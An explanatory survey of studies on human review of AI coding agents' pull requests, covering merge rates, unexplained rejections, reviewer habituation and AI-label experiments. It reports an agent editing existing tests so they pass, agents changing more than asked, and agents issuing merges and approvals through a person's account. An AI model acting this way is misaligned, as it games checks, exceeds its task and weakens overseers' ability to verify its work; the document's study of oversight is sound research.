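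Copilot's monthly merge rate rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in early 2026. Toub credits the team's growing skill at choosing tasks and writing instructions. The project later reverted 3 of the 535 merged Copilot pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of other merged pull requests. The difference is too small to mean much.

Toub's examples show that the number of comments is a poor measure of a review's value. He reviewed one fix for a thread-safety bug in about ten minutes, mostly spent on two minor suggestions, because he had already worked out the likely cause and put it in the prompt. Another fix, in code he knew less well, was a single line plus tests and took five minutes, though finding the bug by hand might have taken a day.

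In a third case, the issue asked for stricter rules on regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Copilot made the change cleanly and edited the existing tests so they would pass. Toub realised from those edits that the old tests recorded a deliberate design decision, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. A passing CI run would have been misleading here, and a dataset would count this as just another failed agent pull request.

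A change to how .NET uses a Windows cryptography library went much worse, and the team gave up on it after more than 20 commits and several rounds of feedback. Toub concluded that Copilot was good at well-specified changes but relatively poor at architecture. A pull request like this produces far more comments than the regular-expression one, whose short review may still have prevented the more serious mistake.

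### Checking that leaves no comment

Comment counts don't show how difficult a change is to review. A reviewer might spend an afternoon on ten lines of concurrent code and write one sentence, then leave a dozen remarks on the formatting of a documentation page. Adjusting for the number of changed lines doesn't solve this, because a short change can be harder to review than a long one.

A reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment. Comments should therefore become rarer if agents improve, but they would also become rarer if reviewers stopped reading. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of the defects that were there to find, such as bugs planted in an experiment.

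Much of the discussion happens before the code reaches GitHub. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half said it had changed more than they asked for. A pull request may need few comments if its developer has already corrected these problems in a private session.

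## Pull requests read by hand: rejections without a reason

Researchers have also read rejected agent pull requests by hand to find out why projects turned them down. Many were silent rejections, meaning that someone closed the pull request without merging it or recording a reason. Estimates of their share range from 4% to 69%, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a reason.

### Samples, coders and agreement

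Reading pull requests by hand is slow, so most studies take a random sample. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 person-hours on 326 rejected bug fixes. With a sample of that size, an overall percentage is usually within five points of the true value. Results for a single agent may come from only 20 cases, and the margin is then closer to 20 points.

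Two people then read each case separately and pick its main reason from a list, adding new reasons when nothing fits. If most cases belong to one category, the two will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Watanabe and colleagues agreed on the category for 68.5% of their 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, but their kappa was only 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement, because most of the pull requests fell into one category, those without feedback.

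Other studies call that category "unknown". It holds the cases with too little evidence to assign a reason, so its size serves as the estimate of silent rejection. A high kappa shows only that two people applied the same rules in the same way, so the estimate can still be wrong. The rules also differ a lot between studies.

### Peralta and colleagues' 717 cases

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected and 364 merged agent pull requests. They started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, removed 1,249 that they describe as reviewed only by bots, and sampled from the remaining 9,799 roughly in proportion to each agent's share. Two of four annotators coded each case, and their agreement (kappa) was about 0.90 for rejections and 1.0 for merges.

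They counted a rejection as an agent failure if there was a visible sign that the change didn't work, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment. Workflow causes included duplicates, superseded work, inactivity and pull requests opened only as tests. They labeled ambiguous cases "unknown".

| Agent | Rejections read | Agent failure | Workflow cause | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 153 | 24.2% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
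| Codex | 113 | 47.8% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Copilot | 57 | 33.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Cursor | 22 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| All | 353 | 35.7% | 31.2% | 33.1% |

Only about a third of the rejections showed that the agent had failed, so a rejection is weak evidence of bad code. Pull requests rejected without a stated reason may still have been reviewed. One Copilot pull request in the dotnet/aspire project went through extensive discussion, several commits and several CI runs before someone closed it unmerged.

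Among the merged cases, 288 (79.1%) had no feedback loop, meaning that no reviewer's feedback led to a revision and no reviewer added commits. As with missing comments, someone may still have read the code. In 28 cases (7.7%) the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer committed changes directly. The remaining 20 were unclear. Reviewers therefore visibly helped in 15.4% of merges, mostly with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions.

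Reviewers gave feedback or added commits on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but on only 2 of the 208 from the other three agents. Codex, one of those three, supplied 46% of this sample but 75% of all merges in AIDev's detailed subset. Weighting each agent's rate by its share of merges in that subset lowers the overall rate from 15.4% to about 8%.

### What the "human-reviewed" filter removed

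Peralta and colleagues call the 9,799 remaining cases "human-reviewed", which would mean that people reviewed 89% of the closed pull requests the study started with. This is hard to believe, because Duma and colleagues looked at similarly popular projects, the AIDev repositories with both human and agent pull requests, and found no human comment on 69.9% of the agent pull requests.

The paper defines the removed cases as agent pull requests without any human comments, but a filter for those should have removed thousands more. It probably removed pull requests with comments only from bots and kept those with no comments. The paper's results support this, because its "unknown" rejections include pull requests closed without comments. "Human-reviewed" therefore seems to mean little more than that a pull request was not reviewed solely by bots.

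Even that may be an overestimate, since a machine can comment through a person's account. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that on 220 of 283 agent pull requests in the crewAI project, a maintainer's account posted a notice that AI agents had written the review. On 162 of them, this was the only comment from anyone other than the author.

The filter has less effect on the estimate of silent rejection. It removed 654 of the 4,274 rejected cases. If all of those had a reason, the share without one would fall from 33% to 28%, and if none did, it would rise to 43%.

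### Why the estimates range from 4% to 69%

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found unexplained rejections about twice as often in the same dataset. They read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people, 654 in all. Of these, 67.9% had no clear feedback, and the share was 69.0% for the agents alone. Watanabe and colleagues' figure for Claude Code was similar, at 64.1%.

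The mix of agents explains almost none of the gap. Nakashima and colleagues sampled every agent equally, but reweighting their results to match the mix in Peralta and colleagues' sample still gives 67%.

How each study treats failed tests matters much more. Suppose a Codex pull request fails its tests and someone closes it without comment. Nakashima and colleagues read only the discussion, so they would label it "unknown". Peralta and colleagues also checked the CI results, so they would call it an agent failure. Together, their agent failures and unknown cases make up 68.8%, almost exactly the 69.0% that Nakashima and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because reviewers did comment on some of those failures, but failed tests could plausibly account for most of the gap.

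A failed test is a plausible cause of a rejection, but the maintainer didn't state it as the reason and may not have wanted the change anyway. Nakashima and colleagues' figure is therefore the better estimate of how often people close agents' pull requests without explaining why. Peralta and colleagues' figure is closer to the share of rejections that remain unexplained even after someone has looked at the other evidence.

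Two studies of rejected bug fixes in AIDev differ even more. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 fixes from every agent except Codex and found no clear reason for 151 of them (49.3%). Alam and colleagues classed only 13 of their 326 fixes (4.0%) as "closed without explicit rationale" and another 15 (4.6%) as unreviewed. Excluding Codex from Alam and colleagues' sample raises the combined share only to 10%, so the choice of agents doesn't explain the difference.

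Alam and colleagues looked harder for reasons. They followed linked issues to see whether another pull request had already fixed the bug, and found 72 such cases. They also attributed 50 of 91 Codex rejections to failed tests. They write that reviewers explicitly mentioned the failures, but this is hard to reconcile with Nakashima and colleagues, who found no explanation on 82.6% of Codex rejections. The sample used by Alam and colleagues also has only 50 fixes from Devin, where a random draw should have produced about 104. For these reasons, 4% is probably far too low as an estimate of silent rejection.

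| Study | Agent rejections read | What counted as evidence | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | Discussion | 69.0% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | Discussion | 64.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | Discussion, CI results, outside material | 49.3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | Discussion, CI results, commits | 33.1% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | Discussion, commits, code, linked issues | 4.0% |

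The share of rejections without a reason also varies with the kind of work. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 38.8% of rejected security pull requests had no explanation. Among those written by Codex, the share was 56.2%.

### Silence on people's pull requests

Human pull requests are also often rejected without explanation. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62.4% of rejected human pull requests, compared with 69.0% of rejected agent pull requests. With only 109 human cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

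The agents differed much more from one another. The share of rejections without a reason was 82.6% for Codex and Cursor, 80.7% for Copilot, and 49.5% for both Devin and Claude Code. Devin's share is low mainly because Devin can close its own inactive pull requests and post a message about it. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections. Counting these as rejections without a reason would raise Devin's share to 81.6%, in line with Codex, Cursor and Copilot.

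A larger and more recent comparison covers code that sets up servers, networks and other infrastructure. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, used pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026, which they collected separately from AIDev. They distinguish openly labelled agent pull requests from those where only the commits show that an agent took part. A language model sorted the rejections by reason, and the researchers corrected its results using a sample that a person had checked:

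| Reason for closing | People | Agent visible only in commits | Openly labelled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.4% |
| Never meant to be merged | 28.7% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Superseded | 12.8% | 21.7% | 10.8% |
| Discarded by the author or requester | 7.0% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Rejected by a maintainer | 5.0% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Abandoned or duplicate | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

People opened many pull requests that they never meant to merge, for example to try something out, and counting these makes rejections without a reason look much more common for agents than for people. Without them, the share of rejections with no reason given is about 59% for people, 56% for agents visible only in commits, and 76% for openly labelled agents. The higher share therefore seems to go with the agent label, not with agent-written code in general.

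One possible reason is that the person who closes a labelled pull request is often the one who asked for it, so they have nobody to explain the decision to. The figures are rough because the correction rests on about 60 checked rejections per group, and the 28.7% could be anywhere from 14.5% to 42.9%.

### The reasons that people do record

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* sorts rejections into four levels. Its sample had 600 cases, of which 562 were still accessible:

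| Level | Cases | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 228 | No meaningful human interaction |
| Pull request | 188 | Duplicates (142), unwanted features (24) |
| Code | 133 | Failed CI or tests (99), incorrect or incomplete work (34) |
| Agent | 13 | Failure to follow instructions (9), licence problems (4) |

The scheme has no "unknown" category, so if a maintainer discussed a change and then closed it without explanation, the coders still had to choose one of these reasons. The 228 are therefore rejections without real human engagement, which is not the same as rejections without a reason. Two people coded the first 100 cases, and their kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.91 after they revised the scheme. Each then coded another 250 alone.

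In 26 of their 306 cases, Abujadallah and colleagues found another cause, unrelated to review. The agent had crashed, become unreachable, produced no usable work or hit a usage limit. One developer closed a pull request after remarking that Devin's session "may have died". Another 53 cases closed automatically after inactivity. Rejected fixes still received a median of one to 4.5 comments, depending on the type of cause, compared with two for merged fixes.

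Nakashima and colleagues report seven reasons for rejection that appeared only on agent pull requests, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. This is weak evidence that the reasons are specific to agents, because the researchers read five times as many agent cases as human ones. The most common of the seven occurred in only 1.5% of agent cases. If it were equally common in human cases, a sample of 109 would still contain no examples about one time in five.

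In the thesis *Software Engineering in the Age of Coding Agents*, Hindi (2026) also finds that rejection patterns vary with the agent and its setting. Hindi recommends that agents check their work against the request, use CI results to revise it and adapt to each project's conventions. Such advice can draw only on rejections that left some evidence, and those rejections may not resemble the rest.

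### Pull requests with no comments at all

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, looked in the code for the reasons that reviewers had not given. Of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects in AIDev, 5,015 (69.8%) had no comments. Projects had merged or closed 4,762 of these. Codex wrote 4,557 of the merged or closed pull requests, and projects merged 95.7% of Codex's. At least for Codex, a lack of comments is therefore much more often a sign of easy acceptance than of rejection.

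The researchers compared each project before and after the change, merging rejected changes into their own copies of the projects. They measured the code's complexity, warnings from a code-quality checker and possible security flaws. They concluded that merged and rejected changes were too similar for these measures to explain the decisions.

Codex is a partial exception. Of its rejected changes, 46.6% increased the number of quality warnings, compared with 29.8% of its merged ones. With nearly 200 rejected changes, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rejected changes may have been larger, so the difference doesn't show that anyone noticed the warnings.

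### Discarded attempts, duplicate work and neglect

Suppose a developer gives the same bug to three agents, merges the best fix and closes the other two pull requests without comment. The record shows two unexplained rejections, although the developer may have compared all three fixes carefully. The number of duplicates suggests that overlapping work is common. Barrak and colleagues also found that agent work visible only in commits was superseded more often than people's work. These counts include only cases where someone left enough evidence to connect the pull requests.

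Developers also abandon their own pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues describe a contributor who opened and closed one on the same day with no discussion. They tested simple rules for spotting unexplained rejections, and the best-balanced rule, which flagged pull requests closed by their own authors within seven days, had an average F1 score of 69%. Quick self-closing is therefore a useful but unreliable sign of an unexplained rejection.

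The rule also misses developers who discard work by Copilot or Devin, because the agent's account opens the pull request and the developer's account closes it. Agents can also act through a person's account. At the start-up in *Who Approved This?*, agent sessions issued 262 of the 317 merges from the technical lead's account.

Other pull requests were never serious proposals. A few in Watanabe and colleagues' sample only ran automated checks, and 2.9% of the rejected agent pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues' sample were experiments with the tools.

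Some cases do look like neglect. Alam and colleagues found 15 fixes that closed without a response from a reviewer, even though the agent had asked for a review. It seems less common for the contributor's side to abandon the work after a reviewer responds. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports this in 3.8% of rejected agent pull requests that had received human feedback.

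Few unexplained closures of unwanted pull requests happen because submitters discard their own attempts. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. Maintainers closed 90.0% of those with a known closer, and submitters closed only 4.1%. The median time to closure without merging was about six hours.

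Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the rejected pull requests read by hand, about a quarter, although the paper's abstract says they gave none for most. Two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, account for 339 of the 439. Maintainers of those two projects gave no reason for about 46% of rejections, compared with about 10% in the other projects.

Somebody must have at least looked at these pull requests to label them "slop". Raskin and colleagues suggest that the maintainers may have been tired of explaining, had a policy of not replying, or discussed the cases in private. The two projects with the most unexplained rejections also received the most slop. That fits fatigue, but a project that gets hundreds of such pull requests also has more reason to adopt a policy of not replying.

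## Following the same reviewers over time

A reviewer who has approved fifty decent pull requests from an agent may read the next one less closely. Researchers call this effect of repeated exposure habituation. To detect it, they have to follow the same reviewers over time, because a difference in scrutiny between two groups of pull requests may only mean that different people reviewed them.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did this with AIDev. They selected the 400 people with at least ten reviews of agent pull requests. These people submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, about two thirds of all the human reviews in the data. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the early ones with the late ones:

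| Measure | Early half | Late half | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | about 9% | about 7% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | not given | not given | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median delay after opening | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | not given | not given |

(The paper's text gives 11.2% and 5.6% for the halves too, but its own figures for the tenths average out to about 9% and 7%.)

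Approvals rose, inline comments fell by 22%, and reviews came much later. But only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Approval rose by 6.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of reviewers' records, and by 14.5 points between the first and last tenths. Both figures describe the same rise, but the gap between the halves is smaller because each half includes reviews from near the middle of the record. If approval rose in a straight line, the gap between the tenths would be 1.8 times the gap between the halves. Here it is 2.2 times as large. The 6.7-point figure is the better summary because it uses all the reviews.

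### Approval usually comes last

Both figures are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has left three reviews, so their approval rate is 33%, even though they approved the only pull request they reviewed.

This way of counting could create part of the rise. Suppose a person reviews three pull requests one after another, commenting three times on each before approving it. Their first six reviews include one approval and their last six include two, so their approval rate rises from 17% to 33% even though they treated every pull request the same way.

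With four pull requests, the two halves would have had equal rates. On average, then, this pattern adds about 0.5 extra approvals to the late half relative to the early half. The effect is very small for someone with 200 reviews, but for the median reviewer, who had 17, it is about 6 percentage points, as much as the average individual shift in the study. In the pooled rate, where busy reviewers count for more, it would account for about 3.5 of the 6.7 points.

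These estimates are rough. The effect disappears for people who leave one review per pull request. One passage of the paper implies that all 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten different pull requests, which would make the effect smaller. It could be larger for someone who handles several pull requests at once and leaves most of the approvals until the end.

Yu and colleagues count each review separately and report no adjustment for this, so their design doesn't exclude it. Several of their results are also what an order effect would produce:

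- The rise was largest for Copilot, at 9.1 points, compared with 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found an average of 3.6 human reviews per reviewed Copilot pull request in the same dataset, but only one to two for Devin and Codex.
- A final approval needs no inline comments, so a late half with more final approvals would have fewer comments per review.
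- The delay runs from the opening of the pull request, so a person's last review of it always has a longer delay than their first.

The order of reviews probably doesn't explain the whole rise in approvals, though. It should matter most at the two ends of a person's record, because their first review can't be a follow-up and their last is often a final approval. Between those ends, the average approval rate still rises from 29.6% in the second to fifth tenths of the record to 35.3% in the sixth to ninth. Some real change therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

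### The four controls

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations.

If agents or projects had changed for everybody at once, approval should follow the date more closely than it follows each reviewer's experience. The researchers fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from experience and date. More experience went with more approval for 65% of reviewers, while the date had little effect. But a reviewer's review count and the date rise together, and a model fitted to 17 reviews can barely separate them. Separating them is especially hard for Copilot's reviewers, because its pull requests in AIDev span only 11 weeks, according to Pinna and colleagues. An order effect would also look like an effect of experience in this model.

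The median size of agent pull requests stayed flat from month to month, so smaller changes don't explain why reviewers approved more of them. Size is a poor measure of difficulty, but the mix of tasks doesn't seem to have become easier either. In Pinna and colleagues' filtered sample, the share of pull requests that added new features rose by about 10 percentage points for Devin and 8 for Copilot, and projects merge features less often than documentation or routine maintenance.

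Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, so an improvement in one product probably doesn't explain the rise. However, hardly any of these people had done enough reviews to allow a direct comparison between agents, and the researchers call the test underpowered.

In January 2025, reviewers approved agent pull requests 30.7% of the time and human ones 37.8% of the time. The human rate had fallen to 29.1% by June, and the agent rate had risen to 41.7% by July. The comparison with human pull requests is the most useful control, because monthly rates don't depend on where a review falls in a reviewer's record. If reviewers had simply become more lenient, both rates should have risen.

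However, the comparison with human-written pull requests isn't matched by reviewer. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of work, only 26 had enough reviews of agent work in both periods for a before-and-after test. The mix of agents also changed, because Copilot and Codex entered the dataset in mid-May. The January rate is therefore essentially Devin's, while the July rate covers all five agents.

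### Whether the agents got better

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that it would be rational for reviewers to approve more often if the agents had improved. Merge rates offer some indirect evidence of whether they had. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from roughly 60% to 80%, while Copilot's and Codex's stayed fairly level. If better code had caused the extra approvals, Devin's reviewers should have changed the most, but the largest change was among Copilot's reviewers.

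Copilot's steady merge rate is also hard to reconcile with habituation. If its reviewers had become more lenient, projects should have merged more of its pull requests, unless new, stricter reviewers kept arriving. An order effect would raise the share of approvals without changing how many pull requests get merged.

Teams may also get better at choosing tasks for an agent and writing its instructions, as the dotnet/runtime team did with Copilot. In Yu and colleagues' data, this would look like a reviewer becoming more approving with experience.

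### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the trend. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust. They may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the backlog. Or they may have come to approve changes out of habit.

The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because people who approved more also commented less. Inline comments fell by 0.48 per review among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points, but held steady among those whose rate barely moved. The researchers argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as carefully.

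That argument is not very convincing. If an agent's last fifty changes were fine, a reviewer with limited time can reasonably check the next one less closely. Part of the link between approvals and comments is also automatic, because a review marked "commented" normally contains a comment, while an approval doesn't have to. As for workload, the longer delays are consistent with a backlog, but reviewers who took longer were not clearly more likely to approve.

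The same ambiguity appears when developers supervise an agent while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that manual review can become habitual. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case approving nearly all of them would be correct. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, so it had a reason to stress habit.

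### The wording of review comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up, looked for habituation in 10,104 inline comments by the same 400 reviewers. It describes the rise in approval as replicated, but it uses the same 11,429 reviews, so it adds no independent evidence of the rise. The figures for the tenths may also rest on fewer people than the first paper implies. The follow-up calculates them from only the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, and its rates for the first three tenths match the first paper's exactly.

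The researchers first tried four conventional measures: variety of vocabulary, how unpredictable the words were, references to specific code, and whether a comment suggested an action or asked a question. None declined steadily with experience. The average comment was about as long in the last tenth (17.5 words) as in the first (17.6). So although reviewers wrote fewer comments, their comments did not get shorter or vaguer.

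They then used sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings are close together. For each reviewer, they averaged the early comments and the late comments and measured the distance between the two averages. The average distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each person's comments at random. So reviewers' comments changed over time, but in different directions, with no shared shift towards less informative feedback.

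Even this may not reflect a change in how people review. Comments on one pull request tend to concern the same code and are usually written around the same time. Splitting a person's comments by date therefore keeps most comments from the same pull request in the same half, while shuffling spreads them across both. Someone who reviewed database code in May and documentation in July would show a large distance between the two halves without reviewing any differently.

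The practical results were modest too. A program used the embeddings to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the later part of a reviewer's record. Its F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later". The paper also tested whether changes in wording could predict changes in approval, but mostly found that shifts in approval came before shifts in how often comments referred to specific code.

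### More agent pull requests get a review

Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for human-written pull requests. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

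The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to between 2 and 3 hours. Human pull requests slowed as well, from about 5 hours to 8, so some of the delay may be unrelated to agents. Agarwal and colleagues note that their findings conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, and conclude that studies differ on whether human oversight is eroding or consolidating.

Their trend also has weaknesses. A review by the developer who started the agent counts as human review. Most of the improvement came from more pull requests getting any review at all, while independent review grew only modestly. The figures also combine all agents, whose shares changed a lot during the period. Some of the later reviews may not be human, since *Who Approved This?* shows that agents can submit approvals through people's accounts.

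*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author and finds no such improvement. The rate for merged pull requests with an AI mark was 71.4% in October 2025 and 71.2% in June 2026, with no clear trend in between. Much of the gain in Agarwal and colleagues' data may therefore have come before October or from developers reviewing their own agents' work.

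The same source reports a steady decline in human comments per thousand changed lines:

| Merged, human-reviewed pull requests | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI mark: comments per 1,000 lines | 2.19 | 1.44 |
| Without an AI mark: comments per 1,000 lines | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| With an AI mark: comments per pull request | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without an AI mark: comments per pull request | 1.3 | 1.1 |

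The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals. For AI-marked work, they show that reviewers left as many comments on each pull request as before, but the average pull request grew from about 490 changed lines to 770. Reviewers may have struggled to keep up with the larger changes, or many of the extra lines may have been in generated files that nobody needed to discuss. The decline also affected pull requests without an AI mark, so habituation to agents can't be the only cause unless agents also wrote much of the unmarked work.

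### How both trends can be true

Agarwal and colleagues measured whether pull requests were reviewed, while Yu and colleagues measured what happened within reviews. Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests a month. At first, people review 50 of them and spend ten minutes on each. Later they review 88 and spend six minutes on each. Many more pull requests are now reviewed, and the time spent on each review has fallen by 40%, but the total review time has hardly changed, going from 500 to 528 minutes.

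Whether the project is safer depends on where the defects are. A quick look at 38 changes that nobody used to read could catch more defects than the last four minutes spent on each of the others. But if the serious bugs are in complicated changes that need the full ten minutes, it could catch less.

Rising coverage could even cause the other trend. If a team starts reviewing the small test and documentation changes it used to merge unread, its reviewers will approve more often and comment less, even if they treat difficult changes as before.

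The two studies also barely overlap in time. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the fall in unreviewed merges had only just begun. Reviewers could have become less careful in early 2025 and more careful afterwards, perhaps once some unread changes had caused problems. No one has published the same within-reviewer analysis for 2026.

### Data that would decide

The order effect would be the easiest problem to fix. Using data they already have, researchers could count only each person's first verdict on each pull request and check whether approval still rises with experience. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* has longer histories, covering 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. But a project's average can change just because its reviewers change, so the analysis would still have to follow individuals.

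Approval and comment counts can't separate the remaining explanations, because all of them predict more approvals and fewer comments. They differ in what should happen to the share of real defects that a reviewer catches, and to the same person's reviews of human work:

| Explanation | Share of defects caught in agent work | Same person's reviews of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improved | No change | No change |
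| Earned trust | Falls mainly on low-risk changes | No change |
| Workload | Falls most when the queue is long | Also become less thorough |
| Habituation | Falls even on risky changes | Little change |
| Order of reviews | No change | Same apparent rise in approval |

To measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, researchers need to know which defects were there. They can plant defects in an experiment, but it would have to run for weeks or months for habituation to develop, much longer than a typical test of how people respond to an AI label. It is easier to track bugs discovered after merging. If the changes a reviewer approves later need more fixes than similar ones they approved early on, that would be good evidence that they had begun to review less carefully.

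## Experiments and surveys on reviewing code known to come from AI

On GitHub, agent pull requests differ from human ones in size, task and who asked for them, so people may review them differently for reasons unrelated to AI. An experiment can remove these differences by giving everyone the same code and randomly choosing who sees a label naming AI as the author. With enough participants, random assignment spreads strict and lenient reviewers fairly evenly between the groups, so any clear difference in how the groups review comes from the label.

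These experiments show how believing that AI wrote the code affects reviewers, but not whether AI's code is worse or harder to check. So far, they suggest that the belief has a fairly small effect, and they provide very little evidence about how many defects reviewers catch.

### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Humans had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021. In two of the files, each participant saw one or two segments under a header naming a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, as the author. Other participants saw the same segments without the header.

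An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. The total fixation time on a segment indicates how long someone spent processing it. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the researchers used jump length to measure thoroughness.

Participants fixated longer on the labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line segment, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line segment. The often-quoted 60% is the largest effect on a single segment, not the average. Very short or simple segments showed almost no difference. Overall, the label increased fixation time by an estimated 39% or so (95% interval 9% to 75%). Jump length didn't change, and the interval rules out a difference much larger than 10% in either direction.

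Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but were no more thorough. This assumes that jump length measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a function line by line twice instead of once doubles their fixation time but keeps the same average jump length, and most people would call that a more thorough review. The paper also cites Chandrika and colleagues (2017), who found that longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs.

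Besides naming an author, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole segment. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and some kept looking back and forth between it and the code. Some of the extra time may have come from the highlighting or the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. Highlighting some segments as human-written, with a similar description attached, would have separated these effects.

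The biggest limitation is that nobody scored the reviews. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but told participants that they wouldn't assess performance. We therefore don't know whether the extra time helped anyone find a fault.

### Disclosed AI use at Microsoft

A much larger experiment found no effect of disclosing AI use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025, giving 1,788 reviews in total. Each piece came with a randomly chosen job level for its author, either very junior or very senior, and a commit message that stated whether the author had used AI.

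The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of the author or the number of comments. But engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it supposedly came from a junior author, and they rated that author as less competent. Senior reviewers were no more prone to this bias than junior ones. The author's job level didn't affect the number of comments, so the bias would not have shown up in comment counts.

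The result for AI differs from that of an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues summarise. Reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among those who had. At the Chinese company, 41% of reviewers had adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used it at least occasionally to write code.

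The simplest explanation is that the penalty fades as reviewers get used to AI. This is plausible, but nobody was randomly assigned to use AI, and early adopters may already have had a higher opinion of it. Most of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

It's also unclear how many participants noticed the disclosure, because the researchers didn't ask everyone. Some clearly did, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback when the commit message disclosed it, compared with 7 of 236 when it didn't. Butler and colleagues say their result rules out a penalty as large as the one in China. But if only half the participants noticed the disclosure, the possible effect on those who did would be about twice as large, and the result would no longer rule out such a penalty.

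### AI as a tool and AI as the author

The commit messages at Microsoft named a person as the author and AI as that person's tool, so someone was still responsible for the code. Other experiments presented a machine as the sole author. In Huang and colleagues' 2020 study, 37 students accepted pull requests less often when they were labeled as machine-written. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe that difference as small in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The supposed author in the 2020 study was an automated repair program from before large language models.

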